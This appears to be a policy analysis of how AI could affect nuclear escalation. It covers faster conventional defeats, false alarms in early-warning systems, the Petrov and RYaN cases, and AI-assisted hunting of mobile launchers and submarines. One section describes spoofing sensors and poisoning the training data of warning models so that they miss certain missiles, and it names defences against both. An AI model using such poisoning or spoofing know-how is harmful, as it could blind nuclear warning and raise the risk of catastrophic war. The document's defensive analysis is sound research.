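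*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, applies the idea to Russia's war in Ukraine. As Russia's forces weaken, its leaders find it harder to tell whether a NATO move is defensive or offensive. The way Russia organises its political and military leadership adds to the risk. Its command systems are deteriorating and under attack, which can leave leaders with too little information or too much. Some of its conventional and nuclear forces are also mixed. On this account, losing raises both q and C.

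Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applies similar reasoning to a war between the United States and China. Conventional attacks can threaten a nuclear arsenal without targeting it, for instance when bombers destroy air defences that also protect nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders might tolerate any one such loss, but several together could persuade them that Washington wanted to disarm China, perhaps as a step towards overthrowing its government. They would also have poor information, because American forces routinely try to blind their opponents. Talmadge suggests that they might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

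Her historical evidence is the 1969 crisis, which led to China's nuclear alert that October. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March, and Beijing at first dismissed Moscow's veiled nuclear threats. Chinese leaders began to take them seriously after learning that Soviet officials had discussed attack plans with other countries. Three times they became convinced a nuclear strike was imminent, and once they suspected that the plane bringing Soviet negotiators carried nuclear weapons. Archives later showed that Moscow had never intended to carry out its threats.

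Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, disagrees. In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he replies that the nuclear threshold between the two countries is very high and says Talmadge's argument assumes an immediate, full-scale American air and missile assault. Talmadge herself calls the risk very low in absolute terms. She also acknowledges that limited Chinese nuclear use is her own deduction, and that Chinese experts often deny their country would bargain this way.

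Much of this dispute is about how the United States would fight. In a 2018 essay, republished by Al Majalla as *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, Talmadge describes the usual American approach as striking deep into enemy territory to knock out key military assets quickly. The first day of the Iran war fits that description. A president might order a more cautious campaign against China, but AI makes deep, rapid strikes easier to carry out.

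### The stability-instability paradox

Confidence in a quick victory can also make the stronger side bolder, and nuclear weapons may not cancel out that confidence. According to the stability-instability paradox, a term that Talmadge traces to a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, stability at the nuclear level makes war at lower levels more likely. When both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither can gain from all-out nuclear war. Each may then conclude that the other would never start one, and that a conventional war, or even a limited nuclear war, is safe to fight.

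The political scientist Robert Jervis drew the opposite conclusion, that such states should avoid conventional war too because any war between them might end in catastrophe. The two views differ over how much leaders trust themselves and their opponents to keep a war limited. AI could increase that trust by making a short, precise campaign seem achievable. McDonnell and colleagues say the effect could go either way, since new capabilities might embolden some states and make others feel secure enough to show restraint.

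India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. The fighting shows that nuclear weapons do not always prevent conventional war. Because it stopped well short of nuclear use, either government might take a larger risk next time.

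The paradox leaves defence planners with a trade-off, because a greater risk of nuclear escalation discourages states from starting a conventional war but makes the war more dangerous once it begins. Talmadge cites RAND analysts who wanted "an optimal amount of instability", though nobody has shown how to measure it. This would be enough to discourage an adversary from starting a crisis, but not enough to make the crisis run out of control.

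### Does a faster defeat change anything?

Horowitz doubts that AI adds much to the danger from a losing state. Nuclear war plans often start from a conventional war that has gone wrong, so planners already allow for stress and short deadlines. Horowitz thinks even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, although shared systems complicate this.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI creates a new motive for nuclear use, but a weaker one to the claim that AI will make an existing motive arise more often. Pakistan's plans provide for nuclear use in the face of conventional defeat, so an opponent that can bring about that defeat sooner makes those plans more dangerous even if they stay the same. Governments may also change their plans. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that states far behind in AI could adopt postures that make early nuclear use more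 likely, though they add that such postures might make everyone more cautious if all sides understood them.

The Iran war gives a different reason for doubt, because rapid strikes did not produce rapid victory. According to the Washington Institute, Admiral Cooper claimed that American forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Yet Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force Tehran to negotiate away its nuclear programme had so far not succeeded. Both can be true, because a government can lose much of its military power and still refuse to give in. The number of targets struck is therefore a poor guide to how close a state is to collapse, and AI may raise C more slowly than the pace of the strikes suggests.

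The war is weak evidence on the nuclear question. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders could not have used them to stop the attacks, however desperate they became. The attackers also did not have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation when they chose targets. The campaign did not test denial either, because the United States was using AI to attack another country, not to stop an invasion. Russia's restraint in 2022 is better evidence, but it is only one case, and the country's defeats did not threaten the Russian state.

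### Colby's remarks on limited nuclear options

At US Strategic Command's annual deterrence symposium in Omaha on 5 August 2026, Colby said he feared a mass attack on the United States less than "a regional war" that began with conventional weapons and escalated after one side used nuclear weapons locally. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) quotes his remarks from a recording. According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he added that leaders might have very little time to decide and that one side could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack.

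Colby was previewing a review of American nuclear strategy. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that he wants "rationally employable, limited options" that give some chance of managing escalation. He objects to relying on large strikes because he thinks a president would probably refuse to order one over a regional war. The new options probably mean more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that a greater variety of such weapons would make adversaries less willing to consider regional nuclear use.

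Neither official made clear whether the United States would use the additional weapons first or only in response. Both said declared policy would not change, and the 2018 and 2022 nuclear policy reviews allowed American first use in extreme circumstances. A 2022 report that Colby co-wrote recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry.

Supporters of such weapons expect them to prevent the war altogether. In an August paper, the Heritage Foundation (2026) argues that adversaries will be more reluctant to start a local conflict if they think Washington is more willing to use nuclear weapons in it. This approach accepts a greater nuclear risk during a war in return for a smaller chance of war, and Cancian thinks the trade is a bad one. No American team in the 15 games believed it lacked a suitable nuclear weapon to retaliate with, and American first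 use never benefited the United States. American nuclear retaliation succeeded in only one game. After China struck Taiwanese troops, eight American warheads destroyed the Chinese ground forces on Taiwan, and both sides then accepted a return to the pre-war situation. Cancian also fears that officials who had paid for new weapons would look for reasons to use them.

Colby, the Pentagon's leading advocate of denial, evidently does not count on conventional strength alone to keep a war conventional. He said in his May speech that a successful defence would leave the aggressor to choose between a tolerable failure and escalation, and by his August speech he was preparing for an aggressor who chose escalation.

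### What decides whether an advantage steadies a crisis

A conventional advantage is most likely to be stabilising when its owner uses it to defend territory. Sinking an invasion fleet denies the attacker its gains, while destroying command posts and air defences across the attacker's homeland can threaten the state itself. The same software can find both kinds of target, so the choice between them depends on commanders' orders. Commanders will often want to hit ports and missile launchers on the mainland because this makes the invasion easier to stop. The strike on Guam in the Center for a New American Security's exercise suggests the kind of retaliation that could follow.

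Limited war aims matter too, as long as the loser believes they are limited. Colby rules out conquering or subjugating a nuclear-armed power because it might see a threat to its existence and respond with catastrophic force. An attacker who expects the war to end at the old border has less to lose by stopping than one who expects the enemy to advance past it. But promises of restraint are hard to believe during heavy bombing, and a government that is winning quickly may be tempted to expand its aims.

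Even if a state believes such promises, its leaders also need to be able to survive defeat. Colby argues that a defeated aggressor can accept failure, perhaps presenting it at home as a kind of success, without endangering its national survival. But a defeat that the nation survives could still bring down its rulers. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024) describes the stakes of a failed invasion as life and death for China's leadership, and CSIS warns that failure might destabilise Communist Party rule. Cancian and Heginbotham therefore want the United States to be ready to win a conventional war and also to offer China a face-saving way out. In their games, diplomacy did far more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from gambling. On the invented figures above, an offer that lowered the harm of defeat from 90 to 40 would raise the chance of success a leader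 needs before gambling from one in nine to two in three. The China teams took three to five weeks to reach the choice of whether to gamble, and if AI sped up the defence, diplomats would have less time to make the offer.

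## Warning of attack: better information and false alarms

When a war is going badly, a leader stands to lose more by waiting (a higher C), but the leader's belief that a nuclear attack is coming (q) depends largely on warning. Warning systems have to distinguish missiles from sunlight, falling debris and their own faults. AI could make them better at this, but it could also cause several sources of warning to fail together, leaving a leader far more certain than the evidence justifies.

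### How a warning reaches a leader

The first sign of a launch is usually the heat of the missile's exhaust, which infrared satellites detect soon after liftoff. The United States relied for decades on its Defense Support Program satellites, first launched in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 as it prepared to field a new system. Ground radars then pick up the missile as it rises above their horizon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), puts the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner.

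Early-warning satellites detect infrared light from a missile's hot exhaust, while radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile itself. A sunlit cloud can fool an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar track on a ballistic path. American officers call checking one type of sensor against the other "dual phenomenology". Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* says that two different sources must confirm an incoming missile before retaliation. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that even an alert requires two independent sensors. The early steps were looser in 1980, when satellite data alone could start a discussion among duty officers.

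That discussion, a "missile display conference", was the lowest of three levels. If the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 display conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, nearly two a week, but there were only four threat assessment conferences. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

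Intelligence supplies a slower kind of warning. Analysts look for unusual military messages, submarines leaving port or leaders moving to bunkers. These signs rarely prove that an attack is under way, but they affect how seriously officers take an alarm.

### What AI could add

Machine learning could help operators reject false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other models could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or recognise readings that point to a broken sensor.

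In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited bids for a tool to merge radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence into alerts with confidence scores. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the tool must show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The tool could support human analysts or feed automated systems. The project covers space and missile threats in general, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon plans to automate nuclear warning.

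Better warning can make a crisis more stable. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) argues that the most important function of American warning satellites was to assure leaders that nobody had launched missiles. Russia had much less of this reassurance at the time, because its satellites could watch American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that an algorithm could likewise give leaders strong evidence that an alert is false. Missing fewer real attacks would also help. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a first strike is more likely to succeed if the victim's warning system misses it. Reliable warning therefore raises A, the attacker's expected loss from striking first.

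Six well-documented false alarms suggest where machine learning would help. Hart and Goldwater list the four that led to American threat assessment conferences, and Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, describes the Soviet and Russian cases. The last column is inferred from the causes of the alarms rather than from tests.

| False alarm | Cause | Would machine learning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
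| United States, 3 October 1979 | A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile | Probably, by comparing the track with those of other falling objects |
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data got into the live computer | Probably not, because the data imitated an attack |
| United States, 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet training launches produced an unusual estimate of where it might land | Perhaps, with a better estimate of its path |
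| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed the number of missiles reported | Probably, by flagging an inconsistent pattern |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds resembled missile exhaust | Only if the training data covered such conditions |
| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket resembled an American Trident missile | Not from the radar track alone |

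The 1995 rocket was hard to classify because its speed, altitude and discarded parts matched what Russian radar operators expected from a Trident. Software that sorts objects by speed and altitude could also have mistaken it for one. But the launch team had sent Russia a notice beforehand, and Russian satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. A system that connected the notice to the radar track would have been more useful than a better classifier.

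Officers dismissed the November 1979 alarm after checking the raw satellite data and the radars, neither of which showed any missiles. A model trained on simulated attacks might have classified the simulated attack behind that alarm as real. But no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. As Horowitz notes, a warning model would therefore have to learn from simulations, which increases the risk of hidden flaws.

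This limit applies more to recognising attacks than to recognising launches. Test flights, space launches and the Iraqi Scud missiles of 1991 provide real examples of rockets in flight. None of them shows how an enemy would begin a nuclear war, so the simulation has to include a guess. If the enemy does something else, the model may miss the attack. Engineers also cannot check a claimed detection rate against real attacks.

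### How much one alarm proves

Even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the alarm with the prior, meaning the probability of attack before the alarm sounds:

P(attack | alarm) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the prior probability of an attack, d is the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, d is 99 percent and f is 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

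Ten million such situations would include 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm signals a real attack is therefore 990 out of 10,989, or about 9 percent.

A second sensor with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both sensors gave an alarm, the probability of an attack would be 99 percent.

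But if one AI model processes the data from both sensors and makes the same mistake on both, every false alarm appears twice. The second alarm adds no information, so the probability stays at 9 percent. An officer who believes the alarms are independent will still calculate 99 percent.

A wrong prior can do similar damage. If a separate intelligence model has mistakenly increased the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single alarm raises the officer's estimate to 91 percent.

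| What the officer knows | Probability of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% |
| One alarm, while an independent second sensor detects nothing | 0.1% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% |
| Two alarms, when the sensors share one in ten false alarms | about 50% |
| Two alarms from one model that errs on both together | 9% |
| One alarm, with a prior of 1 in 100 | 91% |
| One alarm, if AI has cut false alarms to 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |

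In the first-use examples at the start, the thresholds for striking first were 90, 30 and 12.5 percent. After a single alarm, the estimated probability of attack is below all three with the original prior but above all three with the mistaken one, although neither the enemy nor the sensor has changed.

As the last row shows, if AI removes nine out of ten false alarms, officers have much more reason to believe each remaining alarm. This is good if the improvement is real, but if engineers have measured it only in simulations, officers may believe the next false alarm more readily than they would have believed the old ones.

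The number of sensors matters less than whether they can fail for the same reason. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The false numbers came only through data processed by NORAD. The satellites and a coastal radar also sent their data directly to the command posts. Those direct feeds showed no missiles, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that a faulty chip had been replacing zeros with twos at random.

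An AI system that combines all the data could remove this protection if it replaces the direct feeds. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns that analysts and policymakers often see only the combined output and do not know which data produced it. They may then count the same evidence twice. If a confidence score already accounts for an intelligence report that war is near, an officer who raises the estimate again because of that report will overstate the danger.

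Keeping the sensors separate has drawbacks. If each detects 99 percent of attacks, requiring both to sound an alarm lowers detection to about 98 percent, and waiting for the radar leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats this as a timing problem in which an analyst must weigh a false alert against a missed one and allow for the time a response needs. A weak warning can justify starting the engines of bombers that must take off to survive, but not launching missiles, because they cannot be recalled.

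### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known false alarm occurred shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's new warning satellites when the system showed several missile launches from the United States. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle that lined up with the satellite's view of the American missile fields, had set off the alarm.

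Soviet designers had tried to prevent false alarms caused by sunlight. Their satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the visible edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden suggests that the alignment that night may have been the first since the system entered service the year before. The Soviet Union later placed satellites in a different orbit, apparently to add a second viewing angle, so that sunlight would be unlikely to cause a false detection from both angles at once.

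Petrov knew that the system was new, and his superiors had told him to expect a massive strike. He thought the attack looked wrong because "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His reasoning was sound in Bayesian terms. If only one real attack in a hundred would start with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, then on the figures above the probability of attack after the alarm falls from 9 percent to about 0.1 percent.

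The Soviet system did not use machine learning, so the case is not evidence that machine learning is unreliable. Petrov's superiors would have had to believe the report and order a launch, and Forden thinks they might have hesitated to act on data from a new system, so the case also does not show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Forden thinks that if the system had falsely reported hundreds of launches instead of a handful, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles.

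The Petrov case shows that a detector can fail in conditions its designers did not expect. Machine learning models are also prone to this when their training data leave those conditions out. Petrov doubted the alarm because he could see how many missiles the system was reporting, a number that a single confidence score would have hidden. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that it is difficult to explain how a neural network, a common type of machine learning model, reaches its output. This could make a false alarm from such a model harder for an officer to question.

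China may face similar problems. The Pentagon says China now has large radars and infrared satellites that would let it launch on warning. The Jamestown Foundation notes that this posture creates more opportunities for a false signal to cause escalation.

### RYaN and the estimate of enemy intent

When Petrov's alarm sounded, Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of an American surprise attack. In 1981 the KGB, the main intelligence service, and the GRU, its military counterpart, had started a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad watched for lights in government buildings at night, unusual activity at blood banks and other possible signs of preparation for war.

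According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB also used a computer model that combined about 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet power with American power, which was set at 100. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. The score measured strength, and the conclusion about American intent relied on the assumption that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead.

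The reports from abroad were also biased. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming signs they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat those reports as confirmation of its fears. In the Bayes example, such reports might raise the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

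People chose RYaN's factors and weights, so it is not evidence about how learning algorithms behave. It is also unclear how much the computer influenced Soviet leaders, who were already worried enough to order the programme. Historians still disagree about how close those leaders came to expecting an attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983. The clearer lesson is that a modern model trained on reports like those from London would learn the same bias, and collecting more of them would make its output look better supported.

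Current proposals try to guard against this. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American think tank SCSP, proposes models whose outputs analysts would compare with other evidence instead of treating them as finished intelligence. Engineers would keep retraining the models, and a simulator would run thousands of versions of how a conflict might begin. Comparison helps if the evidence comes from separate sources. If the simulations all share a wrong assumption about the enemy, running thousands of them does not correct it.

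### Spoofed sensors and poisoned data

So far the errors have been accidental, but an opponent could also cause them deliberately. Spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor or its data link. An opponent might imitate radar echoes, break into a communications link or design an object so that a model misclassifies it.

A state planning a nuclear attack would normally want to hide it rather than fake one, since a fake attack could provoke retaliation against that state. It might try to make its missiles look harmless, or cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the warning system. A fake attack makes more sense for a third party that wants two other states to fight.

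The main defences against faked warnings are to authenticate data links, so that receivers can tell who sent a message, and to check each warning with a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Authentication does not help if the false signal enters through the sensor itself. A second sensor makes deception much harder, because the opponent has to create a matching heat source and radar track at the right time. But if one model processes the data from both sensors, the opponent may need to fool only that model.

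Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone alters the examples a model learns from. The model might work normally in tests but fail to detect missiles that have a particular feature. Engineers can record where their data came from, limit who can change it, and train a second model on separate data. These measures can still miss a hidden flaw, because a test reveals it only if the test includes that feature. The two models may also depend on the same simulator, since so little real data exists.

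Keeping the system off the internet only partly protects it from cyberattack. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as proof that attackers can reach isolated systems. They also consider defence contractors a weak point, because many have poor digital security.

### Disinformation and catalytic war

Misleading the people who interpret an alarm may be easier than attacking a warning sensor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who once led Project Maven, warns that adversaries could fabricate recordings of political or military leaders. They could also use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators or imitates internal military messages.

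A fake video of a president ordering an attack can make officers more likely to believe a false missile track. Analysts can trace where the video first appeared and look for other evidence of the order. Leaders can also telephone the other capital, but a state planning an attack would deny it too. Forden raised the same objection to a proposed US-Russian centre for sharing warning data, arguing that Russia would never expect the United States to pass on evidence of its own attack. If fakes become common, leaders may also start to doubt genuine reassurances.

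Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI makes this more plausible, because even a third party without nuclear weapons could now manipulate information or attack warning systems. Johnson accepts that attacking warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make such attacks easier.

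His main example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The incident shows that a crude fake can fool a senior official, even without modern AI. It is much weaker evidence that a fake could start a war, because the two countries were not in a military crisis and no warning system reported an attack.

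In a real crisis, a third party might be able to make a false alarm more convincing without tampering with the sensors. If its disinformation raised a leader's prior estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, an ordinary false alarm could raise that estimate to 91 percent. The false alarm would have to come at the right time by chance, and officers would have to treat the disinformation as evidence. False alarms do happen, as the 147 American conferences in 18 months showed.

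Independent sensors offer some protection even after disinformation has worked. On the same figures, a second sensor that detects nothing would lower the estimate from 91 percent to about 9 percent. But the leader has to be willing to wait for that result and has to know that the second sensor could have detected the attack. In 1995 Russian satellites could rule out a launch from American missile fields but could not reliably rule out one from submarines in the Atlantic. According to Forden and colleagues, missiles launched from there could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them.

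## Finding and destroying nuclear forces

A false alarm is less dangerous when a leader has a secure second strike, because the leader can wait until a second sensor reports, or even until something explodes. AI could make a second strike less secure by helping an opponent find weapons that depend on staying hidden. In the first-use condition, this would lower A for the opponent and raise B for the state whose weapons it could find.

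### How states protect their weapons

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, moving them, hiding them and building more of them. A missile in a concrete silo can survive a near miss. A missile on a lorry is much more fragile, but an attacker has to find it first. Large numbers help because the attacker has to succeed against every weapon. Bombers parked in the open are neither hardened nor hidden, so their crews have to take off before an attack arrives. Russian crews had no chance to do so during Operation Spider Web, which Ukraine planned for 18 months and launched from cargo lorries, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*.

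Hardening has lost much of its value against accurate missiles. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two raises those chances to 17 and 99 percent. Lieber and Press attribute the increase to better missile guidance and more exact knowledge of the submarine's own position, so little of it is due to AI. But a state whose silos are this vulnerable has to rely more on moving and hiding its nuclear forces, and AI may make both harder.

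### Hunting a mobile launcher

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison during peacetime, as Govind Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* An attacker that achieved complete surprise could therefore bomb known buildings without tracking any launchers. Tracking becomes necessary once the owner sends the launchers out in a crisis.

Analysts can prepare to find mobile missile launchers years ahead. They study exercises to learn which roads and bridges can carry a heavy launcher, where crews stop, and which fuel lorries and radio vans travel with them. Machine learning can find patterns in thousands of such observations and predict where a launcher will probably go. The prediction fails if crews keep a separate set of hiding places for war.

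A sensor then has to pass over the right place. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe two satellite fleets owned by the company Planet. Its 21 SkySats can photograph a chosen spot about six times a day at half-metre resolution, and Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Its more than 150 Dove satellites cover the whole Earth every day, but at four-metre resolution, so a 20-metre launcher would be about five pixels long. An analyst can therefore search everywhere at low resolution or a few places at high resolution. Cloud and darkness block ordinary cameras but not radar satellites.

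Software must then identify the launcher. War on the Rocks reports Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson's objection that too few images of nuclear launchers exist to train a model to tell them from commercial lorries. This objection is probably weaker now, because newer vision models can learn to recognise an object from fewer examples. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret Pentagon research effort to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, though few details are public.

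As with warning of attack, even a good model would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 launchers shared the roads with a million lorries, a model that flagged 95 percent of the launchers and one lorry in 1,000 would produce 95 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Combining the images with radar tracks and intercepted radio signals could remove most of the false alerts, since few civilian lorries transmit on military frequencies. But launcher crews can keep their radios off to make this harder.

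A sighting also loses value quickly. A launcher that has moved at speed v for time t can be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². At 60 km/h, the circle grows like this:

| Age of the sighting | Furthest distance | Area to search | What takes about this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 square km | A strike by an aircraft already nearby |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,800 square km | The flight of a land-based intercontinental missile |
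| 48 minutes | 48 km | 7,200 square km | The average gap between 30 satellite visits a day |
| 4 hours | 240 km | 181,000 square km | The average gap between six satellite visits a day |

Cutting the delay between sighting and strike to a sixth cuts the area the launcher could be in to a thirty-sixth, which is why armed forces value AI that passes a sighting to a weapon within seconds. But software cannot shorten the missile's flight. An attacker could instead fire more warheads. If one warhead destroyed every launcher within 5 km (an invented figure), a five-minute-old sighting would require one warhead and a 30-minute-old sighting at least 36. The real areas are smaller because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads, but a launcher that enters a tunnel may leave by another exit, and the attacker then has to find it again.

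A drone circling overhead avoids these gaps if the defender cannot shoot it down. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on this in a war with China.

### The launcher hunts in Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. CSIS reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. It also reports that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the next waves.

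How much AI contributed is unknown. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled attack drones into the country. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) stresses Iran's ineffective air defences, which let Israeli aircraft hit launchers leaving underground bases and then block the tunnel entrances.

The 2026 war was a longer test, with Maven in use and far more aircraft. Iran's launcher losses rose quickly and then seem to have levelled off. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that a week of intensive strikes had hardly changed the number of launchers by mid-March, probably because the easiest ones to find were lost first.

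Later estimates disagree widely. Two reports rely on leaked American intelligence: CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. A third estimate, *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), comes from FDD, a Washington institute that sees a strong argument for further strikes.

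| Estimate | Launchers Iran still had |
|---|---|
| Israeli military, mid-March (The Express Tribune) | about a third |
| Israeli military, early April (Britzky and colleagues) | 20 to 25 percent |
| American intelligence, early April (Britzky and colleagues) | about half |
| American intelligence, early May (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | about 70 percent |
| FDD, late May | about half |

Buried launchers account for much of the gap between the Israeli and American figures in April. Israel did not count launchers trapped behind collapsed tunnel entrances as surviving, while the American figure may have included them. The Israeli method suits a conventional campaign, because a trapped launcher cannot fire that day. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 19 March that Iranian missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent. Counting trapped launchers is safer when planning for a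 nuclear war, because crews can dig a launcher out and one missile fired a week late could still destroy a city. By early May Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

American commanders partly chose this result. They were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so they sealed many tunnels without destroying what was inside. Nuclear warheads would make tunnels easier to destroy. But two of the world's best air forces did not finish the job in more than five weeks, and a nuclear attacker would have to finish it within an hour or so, before any crew could fire.

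### Hunting a missile submarine

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. The easiest place to start is outside the submarine's port or in a narrow strait it has to pass through. A hunter listens there with passive sonar, an array of underwater microphones, for the noise of pumps and propellers. A single array usually shows only the direction of the sound, so working out the distance takes a second array or several minutes of listening. Active sonar sends a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance but also warns the submarine.

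In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that might expose missile submarines and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar signals, can improve detection. A model can learn to separate a submarine's faint mechanical tone from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. Sanchez expects gradual gains and considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

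Sanchez's earlier abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explains why the alternatives fall short. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Sanchez relied on unclassified work, so navies may have better algorithms than he could assess. AI has also improved quickly, but software can only extract a signal that has reached the microphone.

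After finding a submarine, the hunter has to keep track of it. A submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in 181,000 square km after a day without contact, the same area as for a launcher after four hours. Underwater drones could help because they are cheaper than crewed submarines and can stay out for long periods, but many are slow. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) gives speeds of 15 km/h for the American Orca and 13 km/h for Australia's Ghost Shark. A nuclear-powered submarine can outrun both, though running faster makes it noisier. China claims a speed of 37 km/h for a new drone design about 40 metres long.

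The drone also has to report any submarine it detects. It can surface to use a radio, in which case it might lose the submarine, or it can send a slow acoustic message to a nearby relay. For this reason, Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make whole oceans transparent.

China is trying to solve the communication problem with a network it calls "Transparent Ocean". Cables would connect microphones and observatories on the seabed, and buoys would relay data by satellite, mobile phone signal or sound. Ships, aircraft and satellites would add observations, and an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine all the data. Horowitz says the system is still in development. Chinese researchers have also tested a quantum sensor on a drone to detect the magnetic disturbance a submarine causes, but using it widely would require a huge number of sensors.

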